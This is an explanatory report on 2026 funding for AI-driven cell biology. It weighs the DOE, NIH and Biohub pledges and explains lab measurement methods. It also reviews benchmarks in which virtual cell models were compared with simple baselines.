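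Some agencies published their own figures. Fierce Biotech reported that NSF promised $400 million over four years for a network of 20 autonomous laboratory sites, more than $80 million for data infrastructure and up to $100 million for AI-ready datasets. NIH pointed to $1.2 billion of funding in the challenge areas. With DOE's $293 million call, these figures total about $2.1 billion. Even if the White House counted all of that, more than half of the $5 billion remains unexplained.

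DOE also announced more than $800 million from members of the consortium. The contributions consist of computing resources and credits, access to AI models, cloud services, expertise, research partnerships and direct funding (Department of Energy, 2026). DOE did not give the share of each. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that by 8 October, companies including Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had raised the contributions to $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits.

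A computing credit is worth less than the same amount of cash. If a company gives a laboratory $1 million in credits, the laboratory can run $1 million of computing at the company's prices, but this usually costs the company less to provide, especially if the machines would otherwise stand idle. Credits would help a team train a cell model, but would not pay for chemicals, microscopes or a technician's salary. This is a serious limit in cell biology, because someone has to make the measurements before a model can be trained on them.

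| Announced | Sum | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025, DOE | More than $320 million | Cash awards, partly from programs already planned |
| March 2026, DOE | $293 million | Cash for a new grant competition |
| July 2026, more than 15 agencies | More than $5 billion | An unknown mix of cash, datasets and facilities |
| July 2026, NIH | More than $1.2 billion | Cash for research, already committed in 2026 or planned for 2027 |
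| July 2026, consortium members | More than $800 million | Mostly unspecified; includes credits, services and some cash |
| October 2026, DOE | $159 million | Cash for 12 projects |
| October 2026, technology companies | $2.4 billion | AI tools and computing credits |

Adding these sums together would probably count some money twice. NIH's $1.2 billion is probably part of the $5 billion, and the companies' $2.4 billion may include the $800 million from July.

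### The new biomedical challenges

Gil said at the summit that the number of challenges would rise from 26 to 33. Many of the new challenges reflected the interests of agencies that had just joined. Human health, which was almost absent in February, now had its own heading.

The challenge closest to Biohub's project is "Predicting Living Systems". The Department of Health and Human Services (NIH's parent department), DOE, NSF, the Department of Agriculture and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) will combine their biological datasets with AI models and autonomous laboratories. They want to connect molecules such as genes and proteins to the behavior of whole living systems, to make biology "as predictable as the physical sciences".

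A virtual cell would be only part of this. A model might correctly predict that rifampicin raises *CYP3A4* activity in a liver cell without predicting what happens to the patient, which also depends on how much of the drug reaches the liver, what else the patient takes and how quickly the body replaces the enzyme. DOE set numerical targets for the power grid, but the White House gave none for biology, and its description offers no way to tell when biology has become predictable enough.

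NIH launched its part of the mission, the Bio Genesis Mission, on the same day. It covers "Predicting Living Systems" and five other challenges:

- **Chronic disease.** Researchers will combine long-term health studies with the Environmental Protection Agency's measurements of chemicals to look for the causes of disease.
- **Childhood cancer.** DOE's supercomputers will train models on NIH's pediatric cancer data, which cover hundreds of rare subtypes.
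- **Drug discovery.** Agencies will link molecular, genetic and clinical datasets that are now separate, partly to find new uses for existing drugs.
- **Industrial biology.** Six departments and agencies will work on turning laboratory discoveries into commercial production of fuels, chemicals and materials.
- **Biological threats.** AI models will search clinical, genetic and environmental data for signs of an unusual outbreak and where it came from.

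NIH's *Bio Genesis Mission* calls all six challenges new, but the one on industrial biology closely resembles DOE's biotechnology challenge from February. NIH's role varies, and for the work on biological threats, the White House names the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, not NIH, as the health agency involved.

### The $1.2 billion that NIH calls "aligned"

In NIH's *Statement on the Launch of the Bio Genesis Mission* (2026), its director, Jay Bhattacharya, said that over $1.2 billion of NIH funding was "aligned" to the six challenges. The figure combines money "obligated" for fiscal 2026 with money "planned" for fiscal 2027.

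An agency has *obligated* money once it has legally committed to pay it, for example by awarding a grant. NIH had already committed the obligated money to particular projects with ten weeks of the 2026 fiscal year left. The *planned* money for 2027 is much less certain because Congress has not yet settled NIH's budget for that year. Bhattacharya did not say how the $1.2 billion divides between the two years.

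*Aligned* means that the subject of the research fits one of the challenges. Suppose NIH awarded a grant in December 2025 for an AI study of childhood leukemia. The grant could count towards the $1.2 billion even if the scientists had applied before the Genesis Mission existed and NIH would have funded them anyway. Bhattacharya said NIH "has been actively investing" in these areas, which suggests he was referring to existing work. He said separately that NIH would soon announce new Bio Genesis funding opportunities.

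The $1.2 billion is also small for NIH. It would be about 1.3% of the agency's combined budget for 2026 and 2027 if the 2027 budget matches the $47.5 billion NIH received for 2026. NIH funds so much research on cancer, chronic disease and drugs that it could probably find that much relevant work without starting anything new. The figure is best read as a total for the relevant research in NIH's portfolio, and it gives little idea of how much extra research the Bio Genesis Mission will pay for.

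### Doubling the pace or halving the time

NIH states the goal of the Bio Genesis Mission in two ways. On its website, the goal is to "double the pace of biomedical innovation, from discovery to health impact" within five to ten years. In Bhattacharya's statement, it is to halve, within ten years, the time a discovery takes to reach the people who need it.

If "pace" means speed, the two goals are almost the same: a discovery that travels twice as fast arrives in half the time. Only the deadlines differ. But "pace" could also mean the number of new treatments that reach patients each year, and then NIH could achieve one goal and miss the other. In a steady system the two quantities are connected by a simple formula:

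treatments in development = treatments arriving per year × years each one takes

If 40 treatments reached patients every year and each took 12 years, 480 successful treatments would be on their way at any time. If NIH halved the time to six years, more treatments would reach patients each year for a while, as those already in development finished sooner. The rate would then return to 40 a year unless scientists also started more treatments. If NIH instead doubled the yearly number to 80, a patient might still wait 12 years for any particular discovery.

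To measure the time, NIH would have to define when it starts and ends. The period could start with a scientific paper, a patent or the first animal test, and end at regulatory approval or when doctors routinely use the treatment. NIH would also need a baseline, and neither its website nor Bhattacharya's statement gives one.

A less obvious problem would arise if, at the end of the ten years in 2036, NIH averaged the times for all discoveries made since 2026 that had already reached patients. None could have taken more than ten years, because the slower ones would still be in development. The average would look good even if nothing had improved. A fairer method would count how many of all the discoveries made in 2027, including the failures, had reached patients within six years, and compare the result with the same measure for discoveries made in 2010.

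Counting innovations instead would produce an answer sooner, but the answer would depend on what NIH counted as an innovation. AI tools can help scientists write papers and file patents faster without helping any patients. Approved treatments are a better measure, but few are approved each year, and most of those approved in the early 2030s will have been in development before the Bio Genesis Mission began.

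The Genesis Mission as a whole has a similar problem. DOE wants to double the "productivity and impact" of American science and engineering within a decade, while the White House speaks of doubling research output. Productivity is output per unit of input, so the two could change by different amounts if research budgets changed. When lawmakers questioned Gil in December 2025, he proposed tracking computing capacity, the size and readiness of datasets, how well the models solve problems, and whether scientists use them. DOE can measure most of these every year, but they would show whether it had built the tools and whether people wanted them, not whether science had become twice as productive.

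Gil also told the lawmakers that AI models can be 100 to 10,000 times faster than traditional systems. Speedups of that size are possible for a single calculation, but they do much less to shorten the time a treatment takes to reach patients. A treatment might spend four years in laboratory research and eight in clinical trials and regulatory review. If AI made the laboratory work 1,000 times faster, those four years would shrink to about a day and a half, but the whole process would still take eight years, a reduction of a third. To halve the total, NIH and its partners would also have to take two years off the trials and review. Better predictions might help, for instance by keeping weak drugs out of trials, but doctors would still have to wait to see how patients do.

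Bhattacharya acknowledged some of these doubts in the NIH statement. He said that people had promised before that AI would speed up discovery. He called skepticism healthy and said it "is warranted" when researchers apply a powerful new tool to something as complex as human biology and to data as sensitive as patients' records. He answered that NIH had built the initiative around responsible governance and data security from the start, and that AI would extend scientific judgment and peer review without replacing them.

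This is a reasonable answer to people who worry about patient privacy or careless science. It does not address the doubt about speed, since a project can protect its data and still fail to bring treatments to patients sooner. NIH could answer that doubt by publishing a baseline and a method of measurement now, before anyone knows the results.

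## April 2026: Biohub's data plan and the evidence behind it

Biohub (2026) launched the Virtual Biology Initiative on 29 April 2026 with $500 million over five years, and DOE and NIH joined just over five months later, in October. Biohub argued that an accurate model of the cell would take "orders of magnitude more data than is currently available". It therefore assumes that a shortage of data is the main limit on cell models. Researchers have published considerable evidence on this since 2025, and it only partly supports the assumption.

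### How Biohub divided the $500 million

Biohub is keeping $400 million for its own work. The money will pay for new microscopes, cryo-electron tomography, tools for engineering cells and tissues, and in-house data production. Biohub has not said how it will split the money between instruments and data. The other $100 million is for research outside Biohub, and Rives hoped other funders would add to it, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg-backed Biohub bets $500M on AI biology* (2026).

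The April announcement invited scientists to get in touch by email, but it was not a call for proposals and set no deadlines or application rules. It listed research institutes that planned to take part, including the Broad Institute, the Wellcome Sanger Institute and Arc Institute, a California nonprofit that runs an annual contest for virtual cell models. Biohub's October announcement named most of the same institutes but not Arc.

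Biohub already had a smaller project of this kind, the Billion Cells Project, which began in 2025. It coordinates 17 sequencing projects at universities and institutes in several countries, with the sequencing companies 10x Genomics and Ultima Genomics as partners.

### How a pooled genetic screen works

The most efficient way to learn what thousands of genes do is to disable them all in one dish, a different gene in each cell. Biologists call this a pooled screen. When they read the results with single-cell RNA sequencing, the method is called Perturb-seq, and it produced most of the genetic data in the studies below. A typical experiment has five steps:

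1. The biologist chooses the genes and orders a short piece of DNA for each. Inside a cell, this DNA produces a guide RNA, which leads the CRISPR machinery to one gene. In a common version called CRISPR interference, the machinery blocks the gene without cutting it, so the gene's activity falls.
2. A technician packs the DNA into disabled viruses, one guide in each, and adds the mixture to a large dish of cells.
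3. The viruses also carry a gene for resistance to an antibiotic. The technician adds the antibiotic, which kills the cells that no virus has entered.
4. After several days, when the cells have used up most of the protein from the blocked genes, the technician sequences them one by one. The sequencing also identifies the guide in each cell, and thus the blocked gene.
5. Software averages the cells that share a guide and compares them with cells whose guide matches no gene.

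Two viruses in one cell would confuse the result, so technicians use few viruses. If there is one virus for every ten cells, the chance that a cell receives *k* of them is

P(*k*) = 0.1<sup>*k*</sup> × e<sup>−0.1</sup> / *k*!

About 90.5% of cells receive no guide, 9.0% receive one and 0.5% receive more. So 95% of the cells that survive the antibiotic have exactly one guide.

All the cells share the same dish, reagents and processing date, which removes variation from treating cells on different days. Drugs can't be pooled in the same way because a drug added to the dish reaches every cell, so each drug needs its own well. Pooling also requires cells that survive in a dish and take up the virus, and many of the body's cells do neither well. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) describes many of the cells that matter in human biology as difficult or impossible to perturb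 directly.

### How spatial transcriptomics works

Growing a cell in a dish also separates it from its neighbors. In the liver, cells near a small central vein normally make more of the drug-processing enzyme CYP3A4 than cells farther away. Breaking the tissue into single cells loses that pattern. Spatial transcriptomics preserves it and can be done in two main ways.

One method uses a sequencing machine. A technician lays a thin slice of tissue on a glass slide covered with tiny spots, each holding DNA strands with a tag for that location. Chemicals make the tissue release its RNA, which sticks to the strands underneath. The machine reads the RNA together with the tag, and software maps each count to its location on the slide. This method can measure most genes, but a large spot may mix the RNA of several cells.

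The other method uses a microscope and leaves the RNA in place. The technician adds probes that stick to the RNA of chosen genes, photographs the ones that glow, removes the glow and repeats with a different set. Each gene has its own sequence of bright and dark rounds. Over three rounds, *CYP3A4* might be bright, dark, bright and *ALB* bright, bright, dark. Ten rounds allow 2<sup>10</sup> − 1 = 1,023 sequences, although researchers leave many unused to detect mistakes. The pictures can show single RNA molecules inside a cell, but only for genes chosen in advance.

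Data from different machines are hard to combine. *A unified framework enables accessible deployment and comprehensive benchmarking*, a January 2026 evaluation of single-cell models, found none that transferred reliably between spatial platforms with very different data. Maps of untreated tissue show only correlations, so to identify causes, researchers need to perturb the tissue or combine the maps with screens.

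### How many cells would be enough

In April, Rives told Axios that most current datasets cover about a billion cells and that Biohub hoped to collect at least ten times more. In October, he said that current datasets have hundreds of millions of cells and that an accurate model will need billions and eventually trillions, according to KSL. He may have been counting different datasets each time.

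Simple multiplication shows where such numbers come from. Suppose a laboratory wants 100 cells for every combination of blocked genes and cell type.

| Experiment | Combinations | Cells needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 20,000 genes, one cell type | 20,000 | 2 million |
| Each gene, 100 cell types | 2 million | 200 million |
| Every pair of genes, one cell type | About 200 million | 20 billion |
| Every pair of genes, 100 cell types | About 20 billion | 2 trillion |

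There are 20,000 × 19,999 / 2 gene pairs, or just under 200 million. Pairs matter because one gene can often compensate for the loss of another, so blocking either one has little effect while blocking both kills the cell.

A hundred cells per combination is realistic but low. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, which introduced an early deep learning model for this task, used two screens that averaged between 100 and 160 cells per combination. For its 2025 contest, Arc Institute measured 300,000 stem cells with 300 perturbations, or about 1,000 cells per perturbation. At that rate, every number in the last column would be ten times larger.

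The partners cannot afford the measurements in the bottom row of the table. Even if they spent the entire $1.8 billion on measuring a trillion cells, they would have less than a fifth of a cent per cell, and much of that money is not available for this purpose. Measuring trillions of cells would require far cheaper methods, which is one reason to put so much of Biohub's $400 million into technology.

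The number of cells can also be a poor guide to how much information a dataset contains. *OCOO-T* (2026) gives the sizes of two standard training sets. Tahoe-100M, a collection of drug experiments, has 89 million cells but only 1,137 treatments in 50 cell lines, or roughly 1,600 cells per combination. Replogle-Nadig has 573,000 cells, less than 1% as many, but covers more perturbations, with 2,013 blocked genes, though in only four cell lines. A thousand more cells with the same drug would make an average more precise, but a model would usually learn more from a new drug or cell type.

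How many of these combinations researchers must measure depends on how well a model can predict the rest.

### Foundation models against simple formulas

The best-known test of how well models predict the effects of gene perturbations is *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025). It compared five foundation models and two other deep learning models with formulas that contain almost no biology.

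Their first task was to predict what happens when two genes become more active at once. The data came from leukemia cells in which an earlier team had raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, and Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested them on the other 62 pairs. They repeated the test with five random splits. The competing formula simply added the two separate effects:

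predicted result for A and B = result for A + result for B − untreated cells

The values are logarithms, so adding them multiplies the effects. If gene A doubles the RNA from a third gene and gene B triples it, the formula predicts six times as much. The formula uses no data on pairs, yet every deep learning model had a substantially larger error.

The main reason to test pairs is to find effects that addition cannot predict. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 cases, out of a possible 124,000, in which a pair changed a gene's activity by clearly more or less than addition would predict. No model identified these cases better than a formula that always predicts no change.

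The second task was to predict the effect of a gene that the model had never seen perturbed. One rival formula predicted the average response from the training data every time. The other was a linear model, which describes each gene with ten numbers and fits

**Y** ≈ **G** **W** **P**<sup>T</sup> + ***b***

Here **Y** is the table of measured gene activity, **G** describes the measured genes, **P** describes the perturbed genes, ***b*** is the average response and **W** is what the model learns. None of the deep learning models consistently beat either formula.

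One result helps Biohub's case because it shows that the right kind of data improved even a simple model. When Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues gave a linear model perturbation data from a different cell line, it consistently beat all the other models. Prior training on atlases of undisturbed cells, which made up most of the millions of cells in the foundation models' training data, helped very little.

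The test was limited to four datasets, all from laboratory cell lines, and to models that are now old. But other teams found much the same. In the Pfizer study *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) reported that a simple baseline beat the best deep learning methods. In *Systema*, which used ten datasets, averages performed about as well as three established models. *VCBench* (2026) tested nine models on genes, drugs and cell lines missing from their training data, and simple reference models remained competitive. All nine did better on pairs of genes when they had been trained on more of the genes in the pair, which again suggests that coverage matters.

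### The dispute over metrics

Some researchers think these tests were unfair to deep learning. *Diversity by Design* (2025) argues that common metrics reward models for predicting the same average response every time, and proposes calibrated metrics that give more weight to the genes that change. Models score better on those metrics when their training penalizes them for making the same prediction every time.

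This is a good objection, but it does not explain the whole result. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also scored the pairs on the most strongly changed genes, and the ranking was broadly the same. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review that weighs the studies on both sides, concludes that "the jury is still out".

Better metrics can also make the models look worse. In *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026), every model closely predicted the overall pattern of gene activity after a perturbation, which is mostly the same as the pattern before it. But their predictions of the *change* correlated only modestly with the measurements. *The Delta Gap* (2026) reports correlations for one dataset, on a scale where 1 is perfect. GEARS, the early deep learning model, scored 0.076 and a newer type of model scored 0.207,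 both lower than a simple linear model.

*The Delta Gap* also tried looking up the most similar perturbations in the training data and copying their effects. This scored 0.211 when the similar perturbations had to be predicted, but 0.592 when they were chosen using the true answers. The second method can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the result beforehand. But it shows that the existing data already contained much better predictions than the models made, so a shortage of data was only part of the problem on this dataset.

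Arc's 2025 contest also had trouble with metrics. Over 1,200 teams submitted predictions, according to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*. Some participants found that they could raise their scores by transforming their predictions, and transformed random data sometimes beat the top models, according to gmdbioinformatics in *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2*. An academic team came 14th with a small model that trained in minutes. One of its members, pablormier, complained of a lack of robust and biologically meaningful metrics in *14th place in the Arc Virtual Cell Challenge*.

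### What larger datasets achieved in 2026

Arc made its 2026 contest harder by asking teams to predict the effects of blocking 300 genes in three cell lines for which they had seen only untreated cells. Teams could use any data from other cells, public or private. The results, reported in DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), are some of the best evidence on whether more data helps.

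| Place | Team | Score | Main data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Illumina | 0.4399 | Its own atlas, covering more than 200 cell lines |
| 2 | FlowState | 0.3348 | 222 public datasets from 128 studies |
| 3 | Xaira Therapeutics | 0.3263 | Internal and outside screens, more than 37 million cells |

The winner had an enormous dataset and a large lead, while less than 0.02 points separated second place from seventh. Illumina (2026) credited its Billion Cell Atlas for the win, though the company sells sequencing machines and would benefit from more demand for sequencing. The winner also used careful statistics to decide which earlier experiments to trust, so the atlas may not account for the whole lead.

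FlowState's result, by contrast, is good evidence for the shared standards and identifiers in Biohub's plan, which should also cost much less than measuring billions of cells. FlowState's two independent researchers had no laboratory and used no pretrained foundation model, yet they finished ahead of Xaira, which had a foundation model and private data. They put much of their effort into making public datasets comparable, since the original laboratories had used different methods and even different gene names.

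Even the best models mostly carried over effects seen in other cells. Researchers had already blocked nearly all of the 300 genes in other cell lines. Arc measured a similarity of 0.55 between the effects of blocking the same gene in different cells, but the ten leading models in the validation round predicted between 0.77 and 0.89. They missed much of what makes a liver cell respond differently from a nerve cell. They also predicted too many effects. Blocking a gene typically changed 22 to 44 others significantly, while Illumina's model predicted about 500. David Burke, one of Arc's AI advisers, said current models add little to a real measurement from another cell line.

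Google DeepMind, which is helping to fund the Virtual Biology Initiative, published a stronger result on 1 December. In *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 564 million cells, then fine-tuned it on 15,905 perturbations in 235 cell lines. They had it predict how each response differs from the average, so it could not score well just by repeating the average. Across 32 tests, it recovered 49% of the signal not lost to measurement noise. Always predicting the average recovered 33%, and the best earlier model with similarly broad coverage recovered 31%.

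Wang and colleagues also used CellGemma to choose which experiments to run. The model screened 15,000 compounds for ones that might make thyroid cancer cells display more GPNMB, a protein that engineered immune cells can recognize and attack. In the laboratory, some of its suggestions increased the protein and helped the immune cells kill the cancer cells, although the effects varied between cell lines. None of the tested perturbations had been in the training or evaluation data.

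CellGemma disproves the general claim that large models cannot beat an average. It is weaker evidence of how much the additional data contributed, because Wang and colleagues changed both the method and the amount of data. On the same measure, CellGemma still misses about half of the achievable signal.

### Whether models improve steadily with more data

Companies that build language models can plan large training runs because errors fall predictably as models and datasets grow. The usual rule is called a scaling law:

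error = floor + *a* × *N*<sup>−*b*</sup>

*N* is the amount of data, *a* is a constant and *b* is the slope, which sets how quickly the error falls towards a minimum that more data cannot reduce. Rives told Axios that nobody yet knows the slope for cell biology.

The budget depends heavily on the slope, *b*. Suppose today's models are trained on 500 million cells and researchers want to halve the part of the error above the floor. If *b* is 0.3, they need about ten times as many cells, or 5 billion. If *b* is 0.1, they need 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 times as many, or about 500 billion. Rives's range of billions to trillions is about as wide as this uncertainty. Axios also paraphrased him as saying that usefulness grows exponentially with data, but under a scaling law each extra billion cells usually reduces the error by less than the one before.

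The evidence for a scaling law in cell models is mostly for a different task. Geneformer, a foundation model, trains by filling in hidden genes in undisturbed cells. In *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions*, which used about 104 million cells, Geneformer's performance improved as a power law with model size. The same group had earlier found that larger and more diverse training data helped. *Assessing scale and predictive diversity in models for single-cell transcriptomics*, another study of Geneformer, found clear diminishing returns from more data. An improved design matched or outperformed models trained on up to 30 times more data.

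Results for perturbations are less encouraging. In *SCALE* (2026), a model with 280 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) did slightly worse on Tahoe-100M data than one with 184 million. *PerturbDiff* (2026) found that neither a larger model nor more computing time reliably improved its predictions. But both experiments varied model size or computing time, and Rives's claim is about data. A larger model may do no better because it has too little data to learn from. *SCALE* also cautions that its comparison of two models does not establish a general law.

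Some of the error may be noise in the data. *Chem-PerturBridge* (2026) checked whether separate datasets agree about the same drugs. Two phases of the L1000 project had an agreement score of 0.239 on 257 shared drugs. The score between L1000's first phase and Tahoe-100M was only 0.038 on 86 drugs. Differences in dose, timing and measuring method could explain part of the disagreement, but a model trained on both datasets would still learn from conflicting results. Measuring more cells in the same inconsistent way would not fix this.

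Choosing experiments well might help more than running more of them. *Single-cell foundation models*, a 2025 review, notes that diverse data often matter more than additional cells. *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (2026) found that predictions were reliable when the response resembled one from the training data. Researchers can check this resemblance before running an experiment, so a fixed budget is better spent on perturbations the model is likely to get wrong than on reaching a particular number of cells.

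### The five-year forecast

Rives expects accurate predictive models by about the end of 2031. According to KSL, he told Reuters that the work would normally take decades and that a first dataset should be ready in about a year. That would leave about four years to train models on it and test them while more data arrived.

Progress since 2025 makes part of this believable. In August 2025, established deep learning models could not reliably beat an average, but by December 2026 CellGemma had clearly beaten it and helped choose experiments that worked. If Biohub and its partners add many new cell types and make their measurements consistent, models could well become good at predicting the effects of single drugs and of blocking single genes in common cell types by 2031. Drug researchers would find such models useful even if the predictions were often wrong, because a laboratory that can test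 only 100 compounds would have a better chance of picking the right ones.

The evidence is weaker for "universal" models that can predict how any cell responds. The leading models still miss many of the differences between cell types, and training data is hardest to get for cells that will not grow in a dish. Combinations of genes or drugs make the problem far larger. Rives told Axios that the advances in protein biology "came through decades of investment".

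His forecast is also hard to check because he has not said what counts as accurate. Biohub could set a target, such as recovering 80% of the achievable signal in cell types that were never perturbed in the training data. It could also measure the missing slope as soon as the first dataset is ready, by training the same model on a tenth of the data, then a third, then all of it. If the error fell quickly, there would be a strong case for paying for billions more cells. If it hardly moved, Biohub would know by about 2028 to spend the rest of the money on better measurements or better models.

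## October 2026: What the Department of Energy pledged

DOE's pledge is the largest new sum in the October announcement, and it could pay for many of the measurements that today's cell models lack. How much it helps will depend on which cells DOE studies and how it splits the money between laboratories and computers. Biohub did not specify either one when it announced the pledge.

### The $1.8 billion, part by part

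Biohub reached its total by adding four contributions.

| Contributor | Sum | What it consists of | New in October? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biohub | $500 million | New technology, data and outside research | No, announced in April |
| DOE | More than $500 million over five years | Measurement, modeling and computation | Yes, but the share in cash is unknown |
| NIH | More than $500 million | Existing data, valued at what the government spent earlier | No new cash |
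| Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and Meta | $300 million combined | Technology and datasets | Yes |

Only part of the total is therefore new cash, as 杨 (2026) pointed out in *Biohub牵头打造AI制药数据基建，规模增至18亿美元* the day after the announcement. Excluding the NIH data, the partners have promised about $1.3 billion for future work. Biohub had already announced its own $500 million in April, so the October announcement added about $800 million, or 44% of the total.

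Some of that $800 million may not be cash either. Biohub describes the $1.8 billion as a mix of "funding, data, computation, and new measurement technology". Suppose DOE reserved 5% of the time on a supercomputer that costs $100 million a year to run. It could count $5 million a year towards its pledge without spending more, because it would have run the machine anyway. The cell researchers would still benefit, but other scientists would get less time on the machine.

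### The wording of the pledge

Biohub describes DOE's contribution twice. In the first description, DOE will invest the money in "lab measurement, modeling and computation toward the international effort" to build an open data resource. In the second, DOE will contribute "more than $500 million over five years in fundamental cell research". The second description adds data collection, imaging and AI analysis, and names the facilities DOE will use.

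Neither version specifies human cells, so DOE could spend the whole sum on bacteria and plants and still call it fundamental cell research. That would fit poorly with a project aimed at human disease. DOE's Darío Gil said the partnership would speed up discoveries in both medicine and biotechnology, but he did not say how DOE would balance the two.

Biohub also gives no yearly schedule, start date, or number of cells or experiments. The only DOE office it names is the Office of Science, which is so large that naming it doesn't identify who will manage the work. The listed facilities belong to three of the office's programs: BER runs the biology facilities, Advanced Scientific Computing Research (ASCR) runs the supercomputers, and Basic Energy Sciences runs the X-ray and neutron sources. Each program has its own budget and scientists competing for instrument time.

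The amount of data produced depends mostly on how DOE splits the money between measurement and computing. If DOE spent half of $500 million on sequencing, at an assumed cost of five cents per cell, it could measure 5 billion cells. If it spent a tenth, it could measure 1 billion. Either would be a large addition to the hundreds of millions of cells in current datasets.

EcoPortal's *El DOE articula esfuerzos con laboratorios nacionales para producir modelos predictivos* (2026) reports that DOE confirmed signing a memorandum of understanding with NIH and Biohub on 7 October. Such a memorandum normally records what each side intends to do, and the money comes later through budgets, grants and contracts. EcoPortal also reports that DOE's $500 million will build computing infrastructure. Biohub's description is broader and puts laboratory measurement first, and it is safer to rely on because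 Biohub is one of the partners.

### Whether Biohub will receive DOE money

Biohub does not say that it will receive any of DOE's $500 million. It describes DOE as drawing on computers, instruments and autonomous laboratories "across the National Laboratory system", which suggests that DOE will mostly pay for work at its own facilities. According to KSL, Biohub's Alex Rives described the government-funded work as running in parallel with company-funded work. Most likely, DOE will keep control of its money, its laboratories will produce data, and Biohub will connect the results to everyone else's.

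DOE could still fund outside groups. It regularly gives grants to universities and companies, and many of the Genesis projects it selected in July pair a university with a national laboratory. It could also give Biohub a grant or contract to standardize data, though there is no evidence so far that it plans to.

If the money stays with DOE, Biohub would have little control over the spending. A DOE program manager would choose the projects, probably after a competition, and could prefer a good proposal on yeast to a mediocre one on liver cells. Biohub could publish standards and a list of the measurements it needs most, but it could not make DOE pay for those measurements.

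### The two biology facilities

Gil named two DOE user facilities for biology. The Joint Genome Institute, which DOE set up to sequence human DNA, now serves more than 2,500 users a year, according to Berkeley Lab's *AI is data hungry* (2025). It reads DNA, makes DNA to order, and measures the small molecules that cells produce. Berkeley Lab says the institute is "reinventing itself as an AI-centric user facility".

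A sequencing machine usually reads DNA by copying millions of short fragments at once. Each of the four DNA letters gives off a different light signal as the machine adds it to a copy, and a camera records the signals. The same machine can read RNA after a technician converts it to DNA, so the institute's equipment could measure gene activity in human cells as well as in microbes. The institute's ability to make DNA would also be useful, because a pooled genetic screen needs a separate piece of guide DNA for each gene.

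Metabolomics, the measurement of small molecules, could show what the extra CYP3A4 does in the rifampicin experiment, which RNA counts can't. A technician breaks the cells open, passes the contents through a column that separates the molecules, and weighs them in a mass spectrometer. If the experimenter added midazolam, a sedative that the enzyme breaks down, the treated cells should use it up faster than untreated cells, and pharmacologists care more about that speed than about the RNA.

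The Environmental Molecular Sciences Laboratory, at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in Washington state, specializes in instruments for identifying molecules, including mass spectrometers. One of the main uses of mass spectrometers in cell biology is measuring proteins. A technician cuts the proteins into short pieces with an enzyme. The mass spectrometer weighs each piece, breaks it apart and weighs the fragments, and software compares the weights with those expected from the organism's genes. The method can identify thousands of proteins in one sample.

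Protein data take longer to collect than RNA counts. A sequencing machine can read tagged RNA from many thousands of cells in one run, but a mass spectrometer usually analyzes one sample at a time, and proteins can't be copied the way DNA can. DOE is therefore more likely to produce protein measurements for selected experiments than for billions of cells.

### X-ray and neutron scattering

DOE's X-ray sources are rings in which electrons travel at nearly the speed of light. Magnets bend the electrons' path, which makes them give off intense X-rays, and a beamline carries the X-rays to an experiment. To find the shape of a protein, a biologist grows a crystal containing huge numbers of identical copies and puts it in the beam. The X-rays scatter off the electrons in the protein and combine into a pattern of spots. The angles of the spots follow Bragg's law:

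*n* λ = 2 *d* sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength, *d* is the spacing between repeating layers in the crystal, θ is the angle between the beam and the layers, and *n* is a whole number. With a wavelength of 0.1 nanometers, layers 0.4 nanometers apart turn the beam by about 14 degrees, and layers 0.2 nanometers apart turn it by about 29 degrees. Finer detail therefore appears farther from the center of the pattern. Software works out where the atoms are from the angles and brightnesses of thousands of spots, usually starting from a guess at the structure.

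An X-ray structure could show exactly how rifampicin fits into its receptor and why it fits the mouse version badly. Biologists can also put proteins in the X-ray beam without crystallizing them. This gives only their overall size and shape, but it is quick and shows whether a protein changes shape when a drug binds.

Neutrons scatter off atomic nuclei instead of electrons, which makes them good at distinguishing ordinary hydrogen from deuterium, its heavier form. Biologists can use this to make one part of a sample disappear. The scattered signal from a molecule depends on how much it differs from the water around it:

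signal ∝ (ρ<sub>molecule</sub> − ρ<sub>water</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

ρ is a measure of how strongly a material scatters neutrons. In a mixture with roughly 40% heavy water, ρ is about the same for the mixture and a typical protein, so the protein's signal vanishes while DNA still shows up. If the rifampicin receptor were attached to DNA, a biologist could see the DNA's shape alone, then change the mixture to see the protein. Neutron beams are weak compared with X-ray beams, so these experiments need more material and time.

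Both methods mostly work with purified molecules. They can explain why a drug affects a particular protein, but not how a whole liver cell will respond, since that also depends on which genes the cell can activate. A virtual cell could use the structures to help predict the effects of drugs absent from its training data, but it would still need perturbation data to learn what happens after a drug binds.

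### Frozen molecules and frozen cells

Cryo-electron microscopy also produces molecular structures, but without crystallizing the proteins. A technician freezes a thin film of liquid containing the proteins so fast that ice crystals can't form, then photographs them with an electron microscope. The beam must be faint to avoid destroying the proteins, so each picture is very noisy. Software sorts the pictures by viewing angle and averages them. The signal improves with the square root of the number of pictures, so 10,000 copies of a protein give an image about 100 times clearer than one copy.

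The averaging works only if the copies are nearly identical. No two cells are, so cryo-electron tomography photographs a single piece of one cell from many angles. This keeps each molecule in its place and shows which ones were touching. But electrons pass only through thin samples, so a technician usually shaves the frozen cell down to a slice about 0.2 micrometers thick. A liver cell is about 25 micrometers across, so the slice spans less than 1% of its width, and the shaving destroys the rest.

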